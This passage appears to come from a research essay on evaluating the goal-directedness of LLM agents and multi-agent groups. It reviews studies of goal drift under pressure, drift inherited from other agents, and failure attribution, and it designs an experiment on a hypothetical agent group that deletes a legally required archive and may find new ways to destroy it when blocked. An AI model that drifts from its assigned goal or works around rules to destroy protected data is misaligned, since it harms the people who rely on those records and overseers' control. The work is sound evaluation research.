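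In one of their grid-world experiments, an agent scored as less directed towards its goal when they made the goal area larger, because more ways of behaving would reach it anyway. An outcome that a group could easily cause by accident is therefore weak evidence of an aim, however often it occurs. They also proved that if an agent can affect its final goal only through some intermediate outcome, it will seem at least as directed towards that outcome as towards the goal, so a harmful subgoal can look like a final aim.

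A low score doesn't show that an agent has no goal, because the investigator may have measured the wrong outcome.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate ability from aim more directly. (Everitt also worked on the previous measure, which the new paper criticises for mixing the two.) They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

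In one task, a model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. The researchers first test how accurately the model estimates a block's height when that is its only job, then calculate how tall its towers would be if it were equally accurate in the larger task. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the calculated average is 17 cm, and the model's actual towers average 16.5 cm. The actual gain over random towers is 1.5 cm and the calculated gain is 2 cm, so the model's goal-directedness is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75.

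Every model tested took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each only once.

**A model can perform poorly while making full use of its ability.** No model performed perfectly on a task that required planning and building two towers, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on goal-directedness. They failed partly because they lacked the ability, so an evaluator would have been wrong to interpret their failures as a lack of purpose. These models are now old, but the point doesn't depend on how capable a model is.

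The method could work for composites if an investigator tested each component alone and calculated what the group should achieve. A shortfall could then come from bad coordination or from the group pursuing a different goal. To tell which, the investigator would also have to test the handoffs, for example by measuring how often the second worker receives the first worker's list intact. Everitt and colleagues measure only commitment to the goal in the prompt, and they point out that a model may also have goals from training, such as keeping its answers short.

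### Agents that drift from their goal

An agent can also start with the right goal and lose it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a stock portfolio with a goal such as minimising its companies' carbon emissions. The agents then received news articles and emails that pushed them towards a competing goal, such as maximising profit.

To control for ability, the researchers compared each agent's investments with and without pressure. If an agent invested 80% of its budget in suitable stocks without pressure and 60% with pressure, its drift was 0.2. An agent that was simply bad at choosing stocks would do badly in both runs, so its drift would stay near zero.

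In a harder version, the agents had to pursue the opposite goal temporarily and then switch back. They were more likely to keep unsuitable stocks than to buy more of them, so an investigator who recorded only what agents did would miss much of the drift. When the researchers replaced the agents' earlier replies with nonsense, more nonsense led to more drift. Replacing the whole early phase with filler text of the same length had much less effect. Arike and colleagues suggest that agents drift because they copy their earlier pattern of behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

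*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the stock-trading test and found almost no drift in any model except the old GPT-4o-mini. But when newer models took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, many of them continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. In a group whose agents read each other's messages, one weak agent could set the direction for stronger ones.

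Some of what Menon and colleagues call drift may be execution failure. Several models recognised that the goal had changed and put all their new money into the right stocks, but never sold the wrong ones they already held. The researchers count this as drift because the prompt told the agents to use the entire budget, and the same models had recovered fully in other settings. But success in an easier setting doesn't show that a model could do the same after a longer run.

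Low drift isn't always desirable either. In a second test, agents set the order of the queue in a hospital emergency room. Their assigned goal was to put insured patients first, but they faced pressure to put the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept to the assigned goal, so the agents with the least drift left critically ill, uninsured patients waiting.

Researchers can also look inside a model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied an agent that had to reach a goal square on a grid. The agent's internal activity contained a rough map showing its own position and the goal, and its actions were broadly consistent with that map. The paper argues that behavioural tests need support from this kind of internal evidence. Looking inside models would help less with a composite whose aim comes from the way a reviewer's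 approvals feed into a manager's instructions, because that aim might not be represented in any single model.

### Tracing a failure to one agent, or to none

Failure attribution tries to trace a failure to a single cause. *DCFA* reports that leading methods on the Who&When benchmark identified the correct step about 15% of the time in traces of 10 steps, and almost never in traces of nearly 100 steps.

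*DCFA* tries to improve on this by first having a language model list the suspicious steps. The model links an earlier step to a later one if it judges the earlier step necessary and sufficient for the later one. It uses these links to pick a likely cause of the failure, then examines the steps around it. For each candidate step, it writes a corrected version of the trace up to that step, leaves the rest unchanged, and predicts how the run would have ended. This improved accuracy by up to 8.27% over the best earlier methods.

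A model predicts how the run would have ended after each correction, and nobody reruns the system to check. The method also compares the predicted ending with a known right answer, so it measures whether a correction would let the system achieve its assigned goal. An investigator looking for an effective aim could adapt the method by restoring the composite to its state before the suspected error, correcting the error, and running it from that point 16 times. If the composite keeps reaching the same harmful outcome in different ways, that error was not the main cause.

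A pattern in a group's behaviour may not be traceable to any one agent. Suppose two workers each choose between disk A and disk B. Each picks A half the time, apparently at random, but they never pick the same disk. Neither worker's record shows a pattern on its own, but each worker's choice can be predicted exactly from the other's. Information theorists call this synergy. An investigator can test for it by pairing one worker's choices with the other worker's choices from a different run. If the pattern disappears, it depends on something the two workers share within a run, such as messages between them or a common instruction.

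A group can have this kind of structure without having an aim. The two workers may avoid each other's disk without moving the composite towards any particular outcome, and developers may have built the structure in. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 multi-agent systems repeatedly and found that the pattern of who interacted with whom stayed stable while the order of the calls varied. The similarity between runs depended mainly on each system's architecture. A group can pursue a steady aim through varying sequences of calls, or interact in a stable pattern without any aim, so an investigator should compare the outcomes of runs.

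### A study of one composite

Suppose the database composite often deletes the legally required archive when it has a storage target to meet. It might be aiming to destroy the archive, or it might be pursuing the storage target after the requirement to keep the archive was lost. The deletions might also be a by-product of separate decisions, for example if each worker deletes old files and the archive consists of old files. The following study could help distinguish these explanations.

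The investigator starts by repeating the task and recording the direction and size of each deviation. For system X, which has a spread of 4 units around a point 3 units off target, 16 runs give a standard error of 4/√16, or 1 unit. The offset is three standard errors. An average at least this far off would occur only about 0.3% of the time if X aimed at the target, so 16 runs are enough to reveal the offset. An offset half as large would need 64 runs for equally strong evidence.

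This calculation assumes that the investigator knows which direction to measure. Searching many outcomes for an offset would weaken the evidence, so the investigator should use one set of runs to find a candidate outcome, such as loss of the archive, and a fresh set to test it.

A steady offset fits all three readings, so the next step is to change the situation. The investigator can first run the control version of the task, in which deleting the archive gains nothing. In another set of runs, deleting it would again meet the target, but the usual delete command no longer works on it. These runs also need a harmless way to meet the target, such as deleting a large folder of useless log files. Without one, a group that only wants storage might also try to break into the archive.

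To find where the deviation comes from, the investigator replaces the manager, each worker and the reviewer in turn with an agent that runs on a different model. Each replacement should start without the old transcripts, since Menon and colleagues found that a sound agent can inherit drift from them. If the archive survives when one particular worker is replaced, that worker was probably necessary for the harm. If the archive is lost whichever component is replaced, the cause may be the task or the arrangement of roles, or several components may share the same tendency. Replacing two or more at once would help distinguish these cases.

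Finally, the investigator tries two separate repairs to the coordination. The first makes sure every message arrives but adds no instructions. The second repeats the rule about the archive in every subtask. The table gives the most likely results under each reading.

| Change | Aiming at the harm | Lost constraint | By-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the incentive | Still destroys the archive | Leaves the archive alone | Deletes it about as often as before |
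| Block the usual command | Looks for another way to destroy it | Deletes the log files instead | Gives up, or repeats the failed command |
| Swap one component | Harm stops if the aim belongs to that component | Harm continues while subtasks omit the rule | Harm changes with that component's habits |
| Make messages arrive | Harm becomes more reliable | Harm falls if the rule was getting lost on the way | Little change |
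| Repeat the rule everywhere | Group works around the rule | Harm mostly stops | Harm falls if workers can tell which files belong to the archive |

No single row is decisive. A group that destroys the archive without any incentive might have a harmful aim or just a bad habit, and blocking the usual command would help distinguish the two. The most worrying result would be a group that ignores the log files, finds a new way to destroy the archive, and gets better at it when its messages arrive.

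The study needs 144 runs, with 16 for the original task and 16 for each of eight changes, including four swaps and two repairs. This is enough to detect large effects. If the archive is lost in 12 of 16 ordinary runs and 4 of 16 runs with the command blocked, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 80 comparisons. A fall from 12 to 9 would be very weak evidence of an effect.

The study still needs assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies. A group that wanted to save the archive but always chose the worst way to do it would produce the same results as a group that wanted to destroy it. The investigator can make the explanation that the group wanted to save the archive very implausible by showing that its components properly do small jobs that involve protecting files.

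It is harder to be sure that the changes don't affect the group's aims, since better coordination could make those aims more consistent, as with the ChatDev repairs. If the harm occurs more reliably after such a repair, the investigator should check the earlier runs for weaker signs of the same aim before concluding that it existed before the repair.
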